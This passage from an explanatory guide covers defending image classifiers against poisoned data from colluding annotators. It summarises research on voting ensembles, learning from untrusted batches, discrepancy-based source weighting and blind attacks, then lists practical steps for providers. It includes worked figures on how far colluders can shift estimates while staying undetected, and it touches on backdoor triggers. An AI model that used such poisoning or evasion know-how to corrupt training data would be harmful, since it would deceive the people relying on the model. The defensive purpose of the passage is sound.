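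Voting can lower overall accuracy more than the poisoning it guards against. On CIFAR-10, 50 voting models reached 70% accuracy, while one network trained normally with a fifth of its images poisoned reached almost 94%. Voting makes more sense when the provider fears a backdoor. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. A provider could use its normal model for most work and have a person check any photographs that the voting models classify differently.

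### Why it helps to know who supplied each item

Theory shows how much a provider loses by pooling everyone's data. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study a simple version of the problem, in which the goal is to estimate how often each of several outcomes occurs. Many sources each supply k observations, and a share ε of the sources may supply anything. They mention corporate sabotage as a possible motive for an attack.

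Suppose 10% of photographs truly show high risk, and 50 annotators label 200 each. If three colluders label everything "high risk", the pooled estimate rises to 15.4%. But those three batches are easy to spot, because the share of "high risk" labels in an honest batch varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. If the colluders stay within two standard deviations of 10% to avoid notice, they can raise the estimate only to about 10.3%.

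A colluder can therefore safely shift a batch by an amount on the order of 1/√k, and colluders control only a share ε of the batches. Qiao and Valiant prove that the best achievable error is proportional to

η + ε/√k,

where η is the largest distance between an honest source's distribution and the true one. Their proof that a method can achieve this covers cases where fewer than about one source in 900 is malicious. Their lower bound holds for any share below half, even with an unlimited number of sources. Recruiting more annotators therefore doesn't help if the same share of them collude, but getting more data from each one does. Honest differences between sites also limit accuracy, which is another reason to assign sites at random.

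Their general method takes impractically long when there are many possible outcomes. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), which applies the problem to crowdsourcing, describes later methods that take far less time.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to classifiers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning.) If an attacker can alter a fixed share of the items in a single pool, no method can guarantee an error close to the best possible, however large the pool is. But if the items come from separate sources and fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, a method can approach the best possible error as each source supplies more data.

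One method measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources, which is the largest difference between any candidate classifier's errors on the two. It keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the kept sources together. Because most sources are honest, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source. A corrupt source can therefore pass only if training on it does little harm.

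With m items from each source, h honest sources and a corrupt share α, the extra error is at most roughly proportional to

1/√(hm) + α/√m.

For 47 honest annotators, 3 colluders and 200 photographs each, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.004. Learning from one honest annotator alone would give 0.071. These numbers leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that merging the sources without tracking who supplied what loses this protection, even when the attacker controls only a fixed set of sources.

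A provider with trusted data can drop the requirement that most sources be honest. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure each source's discrepancy dᵢ from a small trusted reference set and choose weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The first part favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over more data. The provider chooses λ by testing different values on trusted data. Suppose three annotators supply 200 photographs each, with discrepancies of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20. With λ = 4, the weights are about 48%, 48% and 5%. With λ = 2, the third annotator gets no weight, and with a very large λ all three count equally. In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, the method beat training on everything and training on the reference set alone, for every kind and amount of corruption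 they tried.

Discrepancy takes labels into account, so it can respond to wrong labels that a comparison of images would miss. But it is hard to use with large neural networks, because they can memorise the right labels for one honest annotator's 200 photographs and wrong labels for another's, which makes the discrepancy look huge. Using simple classifiers on features from a trusted extractor would avoid this, but the guarantee would then cover only those classifiers.

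Keeping the training data secret doesn't remove the problem. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu) proves that an attacker who knows neither the training data nor the learning method can still limit how well any method learns. In some of the paper's examples, this holds even if the learner knows exactly how the attacker generates the malicious data.

### What to do first

A small provider, with perhaps ten annotators and a few thousand photographs, should take these steps in order:

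1. Train on its own copies of photographs wherever it has them, and record who supplied everything else.
2. Have at least three people supply each rare category, and add photographs taken by its own staff. With ten annotators, a 5% cap is impossible.
3. Measure accuracy by category on trusted photographs, and retrain without any batch that dominates a category.
4. Mix in control items if annotators supply labels, with extra ones from the rare categories.

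A large provider can automate more of the work:

1. Assign sites and categories at random, and enforce caps across linked accounts and agencies.
2. Give each annotator different control items, and send some ordinary work to two people.
3. Train models on random halves of the annotators to find batches that lower accuracy, starting with the categories that matter most to the client.
4. Run a set of voting models alongside the main one if a backdoor could cause serious harm.
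5. Use adversarial training only if most of the data could be poisoned or the client needs a model that resists adversarial examples.
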